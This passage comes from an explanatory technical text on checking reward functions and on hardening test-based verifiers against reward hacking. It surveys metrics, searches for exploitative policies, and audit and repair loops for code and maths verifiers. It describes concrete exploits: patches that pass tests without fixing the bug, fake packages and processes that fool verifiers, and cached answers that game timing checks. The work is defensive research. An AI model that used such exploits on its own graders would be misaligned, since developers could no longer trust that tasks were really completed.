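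Estimates from samples are less accurate. One test used a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2, in a simulated task where a robot arm reaches for a target. A reward that differed from the true one only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but a designer who looked only at the 0.90 would have rejected a perfect candidate.

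A STARC distance is specific to one environment, so the designer has to recompute it if the transition probabilities change. EPIC's upper bound on regret still holds when they change, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter. Gleave et al. note that no distance can have a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. For example, if the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on the state, all policies have the same return, so even a distant candidate causes no regret.

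### Testing an agent with a few questions

EPIC and STARC compare two reward functions that a program can evaluate. Brown and colleagues developed "value alignment verification" to test an agent whose reward may be hidden. The goal is to find a short set of questions that any agent can answer, but that only an agent whose policy is optimal under the person's reward will answer correctly.

They assume that both rewards are weighted sums of the same k features, such as the number of cleanings and the number of dumps. The tester first solves the environment under the person's reward. For each state s, optimal action a and worse action b, the tester computes Φ(s, a) and Φ(s, b). These are the expected discounted feature totals if the agent takes that action and then follows the person's optimal policy. An agent with weights w′ passes if

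w′ · [Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)] > 0

for every such combination. The person's optimal policy is then optimal for the agent too, and every action that is worse for the person is also worse for the agent. Linear programming can remove inequalities that follow from the others.

For the cleaning robot, one inequality is enough. Stopping in a clean room adds no cleanings and no dumps. Dumping once, cleaning again and then stopping adds one dump and 0.9 discounted cleanings. An agent that values a cleaning at 1 and a dump at −c′ therefore passes if c′ > 0.9. The tester can check this by asking only whether the agent would rather stop now or dump and clean up first.

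Passing proves that the agent is aligned if three assumptions hold: the tester knows the person's reward, the features are shared, and the agent always acts optimally for some fixed reward and answers accordingly. Failing is less conclusive when the person considers several actions equally good. An agent might strongly dislike one of these and always choose another, which is acceptable to the person but violates an inequality. The number of questions depends on what the tester can ask about:

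| What the agent reveals | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k |
| Its optimal values | At most k(m + 1), where m is the largest number of possible next states |
| Its preferences between trajectories | A number that grows logarithmically with the required accuracy |
| Only its actions | No finite number gives certainty |

Actions alone are not enough because an agent that acts at random may happen to choose well. If each question has two possible answers, such an agent passes a ten-question test about once in 1,024 attempts. Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing the most informative states to ask about. These tests were often accurate, but they sometimes passed agents that should have failed.

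The complete test can be very short. On a small island grid, where the agent should reach a goal and stay out of the water, two questions about preferences were enough. In a driving simulator, one six-question test generated from a simulated person's preferences classified every agent correctly. In a pilot study, a test generated from real people's preferences was 72% accurate. Much of the method's strength therefore depends on knowing the person's reward exactly.

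A tester who can build artificial environments can check alignment in many environments at once. The tester rescales the person's reward so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has 1, then builds two environments. In every other state, the agent can either stay forever or gamble, reaching the best state with probability α and the worst state otherwise. The agent should stay in the first environment, where α is slightly below the state's rescaled reward, and gamble in the second, where α is slightly above it. An agent that does both in every state must value each state almost exactly as the person does. If α differs from each state's rescaled reward by ε(1 − γ)/2, the agent's policy is within ε of optimal, on the rescaled reward, in any environment with the same states and discount factor γ. Brown's team counts this as two questions, but each one requires checking the agent's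 action in every state.

A designer can also use the test on a written reward. The designer then knows the weights, and can safely assume that the agent acts optimally because the test is meant to check the reward's optimum. After solving the environment once under the trusted reward, the designer can check any number of candidates without solving it again.

### When no trusted reward can be written down

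Outside benchmarks, a designer rarely has a trusted reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest learning a stand-in from a large set of human data and comparing candidates with it. EPIC distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is within 0.1 of the stand-in, the candidate is within 0.15 of the true reward. But the designer has to establish the 0.05 bound. This may be possible if experts can judge enough individual transitions, although people usually find it easier to judge whole trajectories. If nobody can supply such judgments, the designer can't use a candidate's distance from the stand-in to infer its distance from the true reward.

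Gleave's team also proposes learning several rewards by different methods and grouping them by distance, since a reward is more likely to be right if many methods produce something close to it. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods used the same data, because the data may have led them all to the same mistake.

Comparing two uncertain candidates helps find questions to ask a person. If neither candidate's optimal policy is optimal for the other, the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. The designer can show a person both behaviors and ask which is better, and the answer exposes an error in at least one candidate. The person only has to recognize the better behavior, not write a reward for it. However, if both candidates have the same exploit, both optimal policies may use it, and the comparison will not reveal the problem.

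## Searching a simulator for bad policies that score well

A designer with a simulator can train an agent to look for exploits, including any that two candidate rewards share. This works even when the environment has too many states to solve, because the agent only has to act in it. Besides the proxy reward, the designer needs a separate measure of bad behavior, which only has to be good enough to identify a bad policy. For example, the designer could count how often a cleaning robot dumps rubbish, even though training on that count would not teach the robot to clean.

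### The worst near-optimal policy

Let b(s, a) be the harm that the measure assigns to action a in state s, and let J_b(π) be the expected discounted total of this harm under policy π. The search problem is to

maximize J_b(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π∗) − ε

If the worst near-optimal policy, within the tolerance ε, is acceptable, then all near-optimal policies are. With ε = 0, the search covers the same policies as the exact check of a small model.

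For a small model, a linear program solves this problem. Its unknowns are the discounted visit counts ρ(s, a):

- Maximize Σ ρ(s, a) b(s, a), summed over s and a.
- For every state s′, require Σ ρ(s′, a), summed over a, to equal d₀(s′) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a), summed over s and a.
- Require Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a) ≥ J(π∗) − ε, with every ρ(s, a) at least 0.

The second line means that visits to a state come either from starting there or from arriving from another state. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) gives the general version, which allows several thresholds. It also shows how to recover the policy from the solution, by setting each action's probability in a state to its share of that state's visits.

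For the cleaning robot, let x, y and z be the discounted numbers of cleanings, stops and dumps. The visit equations are x = 1 + 0.9z and y + z = 0.9x, so the return is

x − cz = 1 − (c − 0.9)z

When the penalty c is above 0.9, the best return is 1. A 5% tolerance therefore allows z to be as large as 0.05/(c − 0.9), capped at the endless loop's 4.74 dumps.

| Penalty c | Most discounted dumps | Highest chance of dumping each time the room is clean |
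|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 4.74 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

All three rewards pass at the exact optimum, but with c = 1, a robot that falls 5% short of the best return may dump rubbish at 38% of its opportunities.

Which policy is worst depends on how the designer measures bad behavior. Suppose the designer cares only whether the robot ever dumps, and adds a variable to the state to record this. With c = 1, dumping once and then behaving perfectly lowers the return by 0.09, so the robot can do this in 56% of episodes and stay within the tolerance. The tolerance also allows rare but severe failures, because it applies to the average return. A robot that follows the endless loop in 10% of episodes and the intended policy in the rest still has an average return of 0.95.

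### Replacing the linear program with reinforcement learning

In a large simulator, an agent can search for the worst policy by maximizing a combined reward:

b(s, a) + λR(s, a)

The multiplier λ sets how much the proxy reward counts. After each round of training, the designer updates it with a small step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[J(π∗) − ε − J(π)])

The multiplier rises when the policy's proxy return is too low and falls when there is room to spare.

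The best return J(π∗) is usually unknown. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) estimate it by training one policy on the original reward alone, updating the estimate as that policy improves. Their system looks for varied behavior among policies that earn at least a fraction α of the best return. With a simple reward for standing, a simulated walker learned to stand on both legs, stand on either leg, spread its legs and stamp. A designer who wanted the walker to stand still would learn from the stamping that the reward does not require stillness.

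A smaller α gives the search more policies to choose from, as *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) notes. But requiring a fraction α of the best possible return doesn't work when returns are negative. If the best possible return is −10, 95% of it is −9.5, which no policy can reach. Subtracting a fixed ε from the best possible return avoids this.

The last policy the search produces may not be the answer. For the cleaning robot with c = 1, the combined return is λ + (1 − 0.1λ)z. The best policy is to dump forever if λ is below 10 and never to dump if λ is above 10. Training can therefore switch between these two extremes without ever settling on a 38% chance of dumping. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which an agent must divide its time among three places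 and no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that it does.

They prove that if λ keeps changing and the agent always follows an optimal policy for the current λ, its behavior over the whole run meets the thresholds and comes close to the best possible value. The solution is then a mixture of policies, so a designer should save the policies from every round and consider mixtures of them, such as one in which the robot follows the endless loop in 10% of episodes. With neural networks, the agent may not find an optimal policy for each λ, so the guarantee may not hold.

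### Exploits that weak or similar optimizers miss

In their 2022 study of faulty proxies, Pan and colleagues varied four things that affect an agent's ability: the size of its network, how long it trained, how finely it could control its actions and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Some changes were abrupt, like the blocking of the highway ramp.

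The search agent should therefore be at least as capable as the agent that will eventually train on the reward. A simulator can make it more capable, for example by giving it exact positions that the final agent will have to estimate. This may uncover exploits that the final agent can't carry out, but they could become a problem if someone later trains a stronger agent on the same reward.

The type of algorithm matters too. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network's weights and averages the versions that score best. In Qbert, this method found a bug that nobody had known about. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), the agent finished the first level in a way that stopped the game from moving on, and then collected points while the platforms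 blinked. This raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million.

Even the algorithm that found the bug did not find it reliably. Its three training runs averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points. A related evolution strategy never averaged more than 12,775. On some other games, evolution strategies got stuck in poor solutions, so they can't simply replace other methods.

Training with more random seeds does not always produce new policies. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained an agent to score goals, running the same algorithm with 20 seeds. The agent learned only two kinds of shot, one in nine of the runs and the other in the remaining eleven.

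Their method, RAID, trains agents one at a time and gives no reward for strategies similar to those of earlier agents. Two strategies count as similar if they use the same type of shot from positions within 2 meters of each other. In ten rounds, RAID found the original two strategies and eight more. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in hours-long sessions.

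This method depends on how the designer describes a strategy. Some agents scored without shooting, and the first version of the software did not record those goals. Another agent used two positions, depending on where it started. RAID blocked a circle around the average position, so later agents could still earn a reward for about a third of that agent's shots.

### A search procedure

1. Choose the tolerance, the measure of bad behavior and a stopping rule before starting.
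2. Estimate the best return by training on the proxy alone with several algorithms and several seeds for each. Include a hand-written policy that does the task as intended. If the trained agents score lower than this policy, the optimizers are too weak.
3. Search for bad policies within the tolerance by using the multiplier. Start some searches from random networks and others from trained agents or known exploits.
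4. After finding an exploit, block it and search again. Compute each new policy's return under the original reward, because blocking changes the reward.
5. Run every suspicious policy on new episodes and have a person watch it. The worst of many noisy results may partly reflect bad luck.
6. Stop after a fixed number of searches in a row find nothing new.

If a search finds a return above the estimate from step 2, the designer should raise the threshold and recheck the earlier policies. If a bad policy outscores the intended behavior, as happened with OpenAI's boat, then the intended behavior is not the reward function's optimum.

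Fuchs and colleagues stopped one experiment after 30 rounds, which took 48 hours on one computer. Only three of the last 11 rounds had found a strategy that scored often enough to count, so stopping there was sensible. But because the search was still occasionally finding such strategies, more probably remained.

The measure of bad behavior must not share the proxy's mistakes. For example, if both rely on the same camera, a robot that fools the camera will earn a high reward and appear harmless. The search will also exploit errors in the measure by finding harmless behavior that the measure counts as bad. A person watching the policy can catch these false alarms.

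Some exploits rely on a fault in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a search for ways to brake a landing aircraft. The search found that applying an enormous force broke the force calculation and earned a good score, although it would be a terrible way to stop a real aircraft. The designer should fix such faults in the simulator before training the final agent, which could otherwise learn the same exploit.

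When no separate measure is available, a designer can instead assume something about the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the true reward has at least a certain correlation with the proxy. For any policy, a formula gives the true reward under which that policy does worst. In one version, this worst-case reward is a weighted sum of features, so a designer can see which features might cause the most damage. In five environments, training against this reward led to better worst-case results than ORPO, an earlier method. The result depends on the assumed correlation, which the designer may have no way to check.

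### What a failed search proves

A bad policy within the tolerance is a counterexample, but failing to find one is evidence only about the optimizers the designer tried. Suppose an algorithm finds an exploit with probability q in each independent run. If 20 runs miss it, the same calculation as in statistical model checking gives 95% confidence that q is below about 14%. The exploit may still exist. The 20 ordinary runs on NHL 26, for example, missed eight strategies that RAID later found.

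For some algorithms, q is zero, as with the Q-learning robot that never tried dumping. The designer can test a search by adding a known exploit to the reward and checking whether the search finds it. If it doesn't, its failure to find other exploits is only weak evidence that there are none.

Fuchs and colleagues point out that an old exploit may still work after developers change the goalie, even if a new search doesn't find it, because different seeds find different strategies. Rerunning the old agent isn't a reliable test either, since a small change in the goalie can make the agent fail even if the exploit remains. They recommend that a person try to reproduce the old strategy.

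### Repairing a reward with a reference policy

Once a search has found an exploit, the designer has to change the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this with a method called PBRR. It needs a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
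2. Collect trajectories from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask which trajectory is better in each pair.
4. Learn a correction g(s, a, s′) and add it to the original proxy.

The correction g has to fit the preferences while changing the proxy as little as possible. If the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, PBRR pushes g toward zero on both trajectories. If the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, PBRR pushes g toward zero only on the better trajectory, which favors lowering the reward of the worse one. Raising the reward along the better trajectory instead could teach the agent to copy the reference policy's mistakes.

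The paper proves that if a round produces the same optimal policy as the previous round, that policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof uses the shortfalls V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a) from the exact check. An optimal policy's trajectories have no shortfall under the repaired reward, so they are at least as good as any reference trajectory under that reward. The repaired reward ranks every pair as the person does, so these trajectories are also at least as good under the true reward.

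This theorem requires error-free preferences that compare trajectories by their true shortfalls and cover every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce. Training must also find the exact optimum. Even then, the repaired reward may have the wrong optimum. The paper gives a small example in which the repaired policy beats the reference policy but misses a better option. The proxy already correctly ranks the repaired policy above the reference policy, so more comparisons between them do not change it.

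The researchers tested PBRR on four tasks from Pan and colleagues' study, using preferences simulated from the true reward.

| Task | What the faulty proxy encouraged | Preferences per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Strict lockdowns even with few infections | 6,241 | Significantly better than every alternative in at least one round |
| Insulin | Cheap treatment at the expense of health | 1,521 | Significantly better than every alternative in at least one round |
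| Highway traffic | Blocking the ramp | 361 | About as good as learning a reward from scratch |
| Watering tomatoes | Staying at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 | Significantly better than every alternative in at least one round |

PBRR beat the reference policy on all four tasks. It did about as well with a randomly initialized reference policy, so the reference mainly needs to provide a useful contrast. PBRR failed on the tomato task when a random neural network replaced the original proxy, because it relies on that proxy being partly right.

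The team also trained new policies on three of the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. The results stayed good for traffic and improved for the pandemic, but eventually worsened for insulin. They suggest training for the same number of steps as during the repair, but this relies on the agent being too weak to find the remaining fault. A designer should therefore search a repaired reward again with a stronger optimizer than the one used to repair it.

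## Auditing rewards computed by tests and answer checkers

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with a reward computed by a program. This verifier, such as an answer checker or a test suite, gives a reward of 1 if it accepts the model's answer and 0 if it does not. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace the name of this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to the training recipe for the model Tülu 3. Tan's Dafny experiment, in which a model exploited weak contracts, used RLVR.

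The expected return under such a reward is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, point out that this objective does not distinguish correct answers from wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If every prompt has a correct answer that the verifier accepts, some optimal policy does the task. But if the verifier also accepts one wrong answer to one prompt, another optimal policy gives that wrong answer, and the reward fails the "every optimal policy" criterion. Few real verifiers could meet that criterion for every possible output, so an audit looks for wrong answers that a model could plausibly find.

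### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers accepted and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers rejected. If the errors are random, a wrong answer has an expected reward of ρ⁺ and a correct one has an expected reward of 1 − ρ⁻. The difference is

(1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺ = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

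A verifier that randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones gives an average reward of 0.2 for a wrong answer and 0.7 for a correct one. Answering correctly is still optimal as long as correct answers earn a higher average reward than wrong ones.

A program with a bug usually makes the same mistake on the same kind of input, so its errors are rarely random. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of problems and the verifier rejects 10% of correct solutions. Trying to solve the problems then earns 0.54 on average. A kind of wrong answer that the verifier always accepts earns 1, and even one that it accepts 60% of the time earns more than 0.54. Such answers may be so rare at the start that ρ⁺ is almost zero, but training makes the answers that earn the most more common. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing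 "python" reduced a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

False negatives usually do less damage than false positives, because the model can learn to write correct answers in a form that the verifier accepts. They slow learning and can have odd side effects. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that switched to Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. False negatives are more serious when the verifier rejects every correct answer to a prompt, because the model can then earn the reward only by exploiting a fault in the verifier.

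Which error is more common depends on the verifier. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a language model judge, tested on 450 hand-labeled trajectories of agents using simulated phone apps. Only 53% of the trajectories the judge accepted were real successes, compared with 99% for a verifier that checked each change the agent made against a reference sequence and used a language model only for flexible content such as message text.

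Developers can't find false positives by watching rewards during training. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically, and any alarm based only on the training record goes off equally often. More verdicts from the same verifier don't help, so an auditor needs separate evidence of correctness, such as a reference solution, additional tests or a person's judgment.

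### The audit, step by step

1. Generate wrong answers. Corrupt correct ones, reuse known exploits, or ask a language model to pass without doing the task.
2. Run them through the verifier and keep the ones it accepts.
3. Confirm by execution that these really are wrong, for example by comparing them with a reference solution on new inputs.
4. Repair the verifier. Run each new test on the reference solution, which it must accept, and on the exploit, which it must reject.
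5. Check that other correct solutions still pass.
6. Attack the repaired verifier, and stop after a fixed number of attacks in a row have failed.

### Fuzzing a verifier with a stricter copy

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to find bugs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) and short programs. Each verifier had a lax version with common mistakes and a strict version without them. Any answer that the lax version accepts and the strict one rejects is a possible exploit.

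Over ten runs, the lax versions accepted an average of 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray then added the missing checks one at a time to see which mattered.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted at first | Still accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83%, taking the first number as the answer | Marked final answer 23%, no contradictory answers 23%, tight number comparison 0% |
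| Tool calls | 87%, checking only that required fields exist | Tool name 75%, argument values 37%, no extra fields 25%, no duplicate fields 12%, exact format 0% |
| Programs | 55%, accepting printed text as a result | Returned values 26%, hidden tests 0% |

Requiring a marked final answer removed most of the arithmetic errors, while the check for contradictory answers removed none of those that remained.

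Ray planted these faults deliberately and treated the strict version as the truth, so the percentages don't estimate how often real verifiers fail. In a smaller test of existing software, the answer checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right number in passing without marking it as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on what the prompt asked for. A stricter checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify.

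A third program, a validator for tool calls, also had no false positives on 80 wrong calls. It could not parse any of them, so the test did not measure whether it would catch a wrong call in the right format. Ray therefore recommends reporting the share of answers parsed and accepted alongside the false-positive rate. The test set should also include correct answers, because a verifier that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero.

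A model can find such faults without seeing the verifier's code. In 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, a search that observed only the rewards found a wrong answer that the verifier accepted within two attempts, and it never needed more than four. However, the search chose from a fixed set of templates, which makes the problem easier than it would be for a model writing freely.

### Confirming exploits against a reference fix

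For larger tasks, an auditor can't list the likely mistakes in advance but can ask a language model to look for them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported bugs in real software, each with a test suite and a reference fix. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, received the bug report, the tests that a fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It could propose up to three patches per task meant to pass the tests without solving the problem.

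Patches passed on 14 of the 49 tasks. Rajan then checked whether these patches were really wrong. A text comparison removed copies of the reference fix, and a script compared the behavior of each remaining patch with that of the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it. That left 11 exploitable tasks, or 22.4%. Using the test results alone would have given 28.6%, the figure in the first version of Rajan's paper.

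The check matters more when the attacker can't see the reference fix. In three runs under that condition, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 91 passing patches, and 28 of them matched the reference fix. In those 28 cases, the model solved the task even though the prompt told it to cheat. It may have memorized the published fix, or the correct fix may have been the shortest patch that passed.

| Attacker | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where the difference appears on an input from the bug report |
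|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is a stricter measure, because a patch that differs from the reference fix only on other inputs may be a valid alternative.

The tests were the same in all three rows, so an exploit rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on how many times the attacker tries. Sonnet 5.5 found exploits on 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three separate runs, but on 35 different tasks across all three. A reported rate is hard to interpret without the attacker's name, the information it had and the number of runs. The sample is small and covers only two software projects.

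These rates apply when a model is trying to cheat. To see what tests reward in ordinary use, Rajan examined data used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Every patch in the data had passed its tests. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently from that fix on an input from the bug report. A language model reviewed these differences and judged most harmless, for example because only the order of the results changed. It classed 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong fixes, and a comparison with a second model's review gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. In a newer dataset from Nvidia, the share was 2.3%. No person checked these labels.

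The rule for calling a patch wrong can change an audit's result even more than the choice of attacker. On the benchmark DeepSWE, Rajan confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) as wrong. According to Rajan, *TestJack* (2026) rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but Rajan also counted a patch as wrong only if it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so 0.9% is a lower bound.

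Attacks by language models also miss some faults. For 40 scientific tasks, Rajan corrupted the reference outputs by scaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows or deleting values. Five of the graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows in each table and its smallest value. An agent given an hour per task to attack the graders had finished its attempts on four of these five tasks and failed on all four. Corrupting correct outputs takes few resources and no language model, so an auditor can do it in addition to running attacks.

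### Repairs that reject correct work

An auditor who finds an exploit can add a test that rejects it, but a faulty test may reject correct solutions too. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests, and of the 105 that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. The mistakes included wrong import paths and a check that required the opposite of the documented behavior. If a developer added one of these faulty tests to the reward, a model could no longer earn that reward by fixing the bug correctly.

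A language model is not a reliable judge of such repairs. Rajan used one to judge whether each new test blocked its exploit, then ran the tests to check. Execution could settle 61 of the judge's 92 positive verdicts. The test worked in 31 of these cases, rejected the reference fix in 14, and accepted the exploit in 16. Discarding tests that rejected the reference fix helped, but 16 of the 42 remaining verdicts that execution could settle were still wrong. In one run the judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Rajan later produced tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM data. When run, each test accepted the reference fix and rejected the wrong one.

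Auditing software can fail silently, just as a verifier can. One of Rajan's scripts applied whichever parts of a patch fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests, so it tested patches that nobody had written. An audit program should stop with an error if it can't apply a patch in full.

A task may have many correct solutions, so a test that accepts the reference fix may still reject other correct ones. *TestJack* uses a second language model to recheck each new test against the task description alone and remove any that enforce incidental choices in the reference fix. It also runs the benchmark's tests on the unrepaired software, because tests that already pass there provide no evidence about the patch.

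In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors. To save time, they checked repairs only against the reference solution. Some repairs blocked a legitimate way of loading code, which nobody noticed at first because the reference solution did not use it.

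Strict verifiers often reject correct work even without such repairs. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which the tests for at least 59.4% of the tasks rejected correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of answers, all mathematically identical to the reference answer.

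A false positive that a model can produce at will is usually worse than a false negative, because it changes which behavior is optimal. Designers can often avoid choosing between the two errors by making the task more precise. For example, if the prompt states the required format, a strict checker rejects fewer correct answers. If a task's tests still reject most correct solutions, removing the task is safer than keeping it, because the model would have little to learn from except exploits.

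### Attacking and repairing in a loop

Repairing one exploit often leaves others. Zhong and colleagues asked three language models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the verifiers, and found exploits for 323 of the tasks (16%). One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Agents passed its verifier in three unrelated ways, using fake software packages, a fake process, or a fake version of the program that reports the screen sizes.

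Researchers built a loop with three roles to repair verifiers that can be exploited. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier to reject the exploit, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps a change only if the solver still passes, and it ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. On KernelBench, the success rate of exploits from published reports fell from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%. All KernelBench tasks share one verifier, so a repair found on one task can protect the others, while most Terminal Bench tasks have their own tests.

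In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a weaker model could use this loop to protect verifiers against a stronger one. Before the loop starts, their method moves the verifier into a separate container and copies over only the files the task calls for, so an agent can't tamper with the programs the verifier uses. During the loop, the hacker can read the verifier's code. Every repair must pass a review, and the repaired verifier must accept a collection of known correct solutions and allow a fresh solver to complete the task.

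GPT-5.6-Luna hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks this way. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then attempted each task three times under each of four conditions. The table gives its success rate per attempt.

| What Opus 5 did | Original verifier | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacked with descriptions of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
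| Attacked after reading the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Did the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Attacks without hints became much rarer, and honest attempts succeeded almost as often as before. But most of the faults an informed attacker could use remained. When Opus 5 could read the code, it found at least one exploit on 71.6% of the hardened tasks. A model in training normally can't read the verifier, but it makes a very large number of attempts and gets a reward after each one, so three attempts without hints may understate the risk. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, decided which of the attacks that earned full reward were exploits, and Rajan's results are a reason to treat such judgments with caution.

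The full loop reduced Opus 5's success rate after reading the verifier's code to 63.1%, and removing parts of the method made it less effective. The rate stayed at 91.2% when the hacker could not read the code during the loop, and it was 92.8% without the separate container. Collecting up to 15 exploits first and then repairing the verifier once reduced it to 72.5%.

Without any checks on the repairs, this rate fell further, to 57.5%, but honest attempts succeeded only 71.2% of the time because the repaired verifiers were stricter and had started to reject good work. The fresh solver caught some errors that testing against the stored solutions missed. In one task, a repaired verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions but failed to copy a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The fixer added the file to the list of files to copy, and both the old and new solutions passed.

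One KernelBench task shows why several rounds are necessary. The first exploits tampered with or copied the reference results. After the fixer blocked these, a submission computed correct results during the correctness check and did almost no work while the verifier measured its speed. The fixer then made the verifier check the results of the timed runs too. The next submission computed the answer once and reused it, which worked because every timed run had the same input. Giving each run a different input stopped this, and the next three attacks failed.

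The loop cost about $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, not counting some of the reviewing. At that price, a developer can afford to rerun it with each new attacker.

### Screening before a production run

Large training runs are expensive, so laboratories have a reason to find faults before they start. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning that cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models. The team screened its coding tasks in several stages:

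1. An agent attempts each task four times. A second agent reads the task, the tests, the reference fix and all four attempts, and decides for itself which attempts are correct. A passing attempt that it considers wrong suggests a false positive, and a failing attempt that it considers correct suggests a false negative.
2. The tests for the bug must fail before the reference fix and pass after it, with the same results in eight repeated runs. This removes tests that pass or fail by chance.
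3. The team deletes anything that could reveal the solution, such as later versions in the project's history, build logs and cached files, and blocks network access to published fixes.
4. An agent searches for remaining exploits. The team fixes what it finds and runs it again, until it finds no exploit in any environment.

The agent in the last step found many routes that the team had not seen in earlier training and had missed in its cleanup. Several further rounds exposed more weaknesses. The agent's eventual failure to find more is evidence only about that agent, as with a failed search in a simulator.

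Xiaomi's team also replaced a verifier that produced both false positives and false negatives on tasks where a model has to write an input that triggers a particular security flaw. An existing benchmark accepts an input if it crashes the flawed version of the software but not the repaired one. This rejects correct inputs when the repair was incomplete, and it can give the wrong verdict when the two versions differ in other ways. Xiaomi's verifier instead checks whether the crash matches the type and location in the original error report, and the prompt includes that type and location. This more precise specification reduced both kinds of error.

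Other developers use similar layers of protection. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes cleaning the environments, blocking suspicious commands while the agent works, and reviewing the finished trajectories. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits into five classes: leaked reference answers, solutions that an agent can recover from its environment, delegation in tasks that require building something from scratch, lookup tables, and constant answers that earn some reward on every problem. An auditor can begin the first step of an audit with a list like this.

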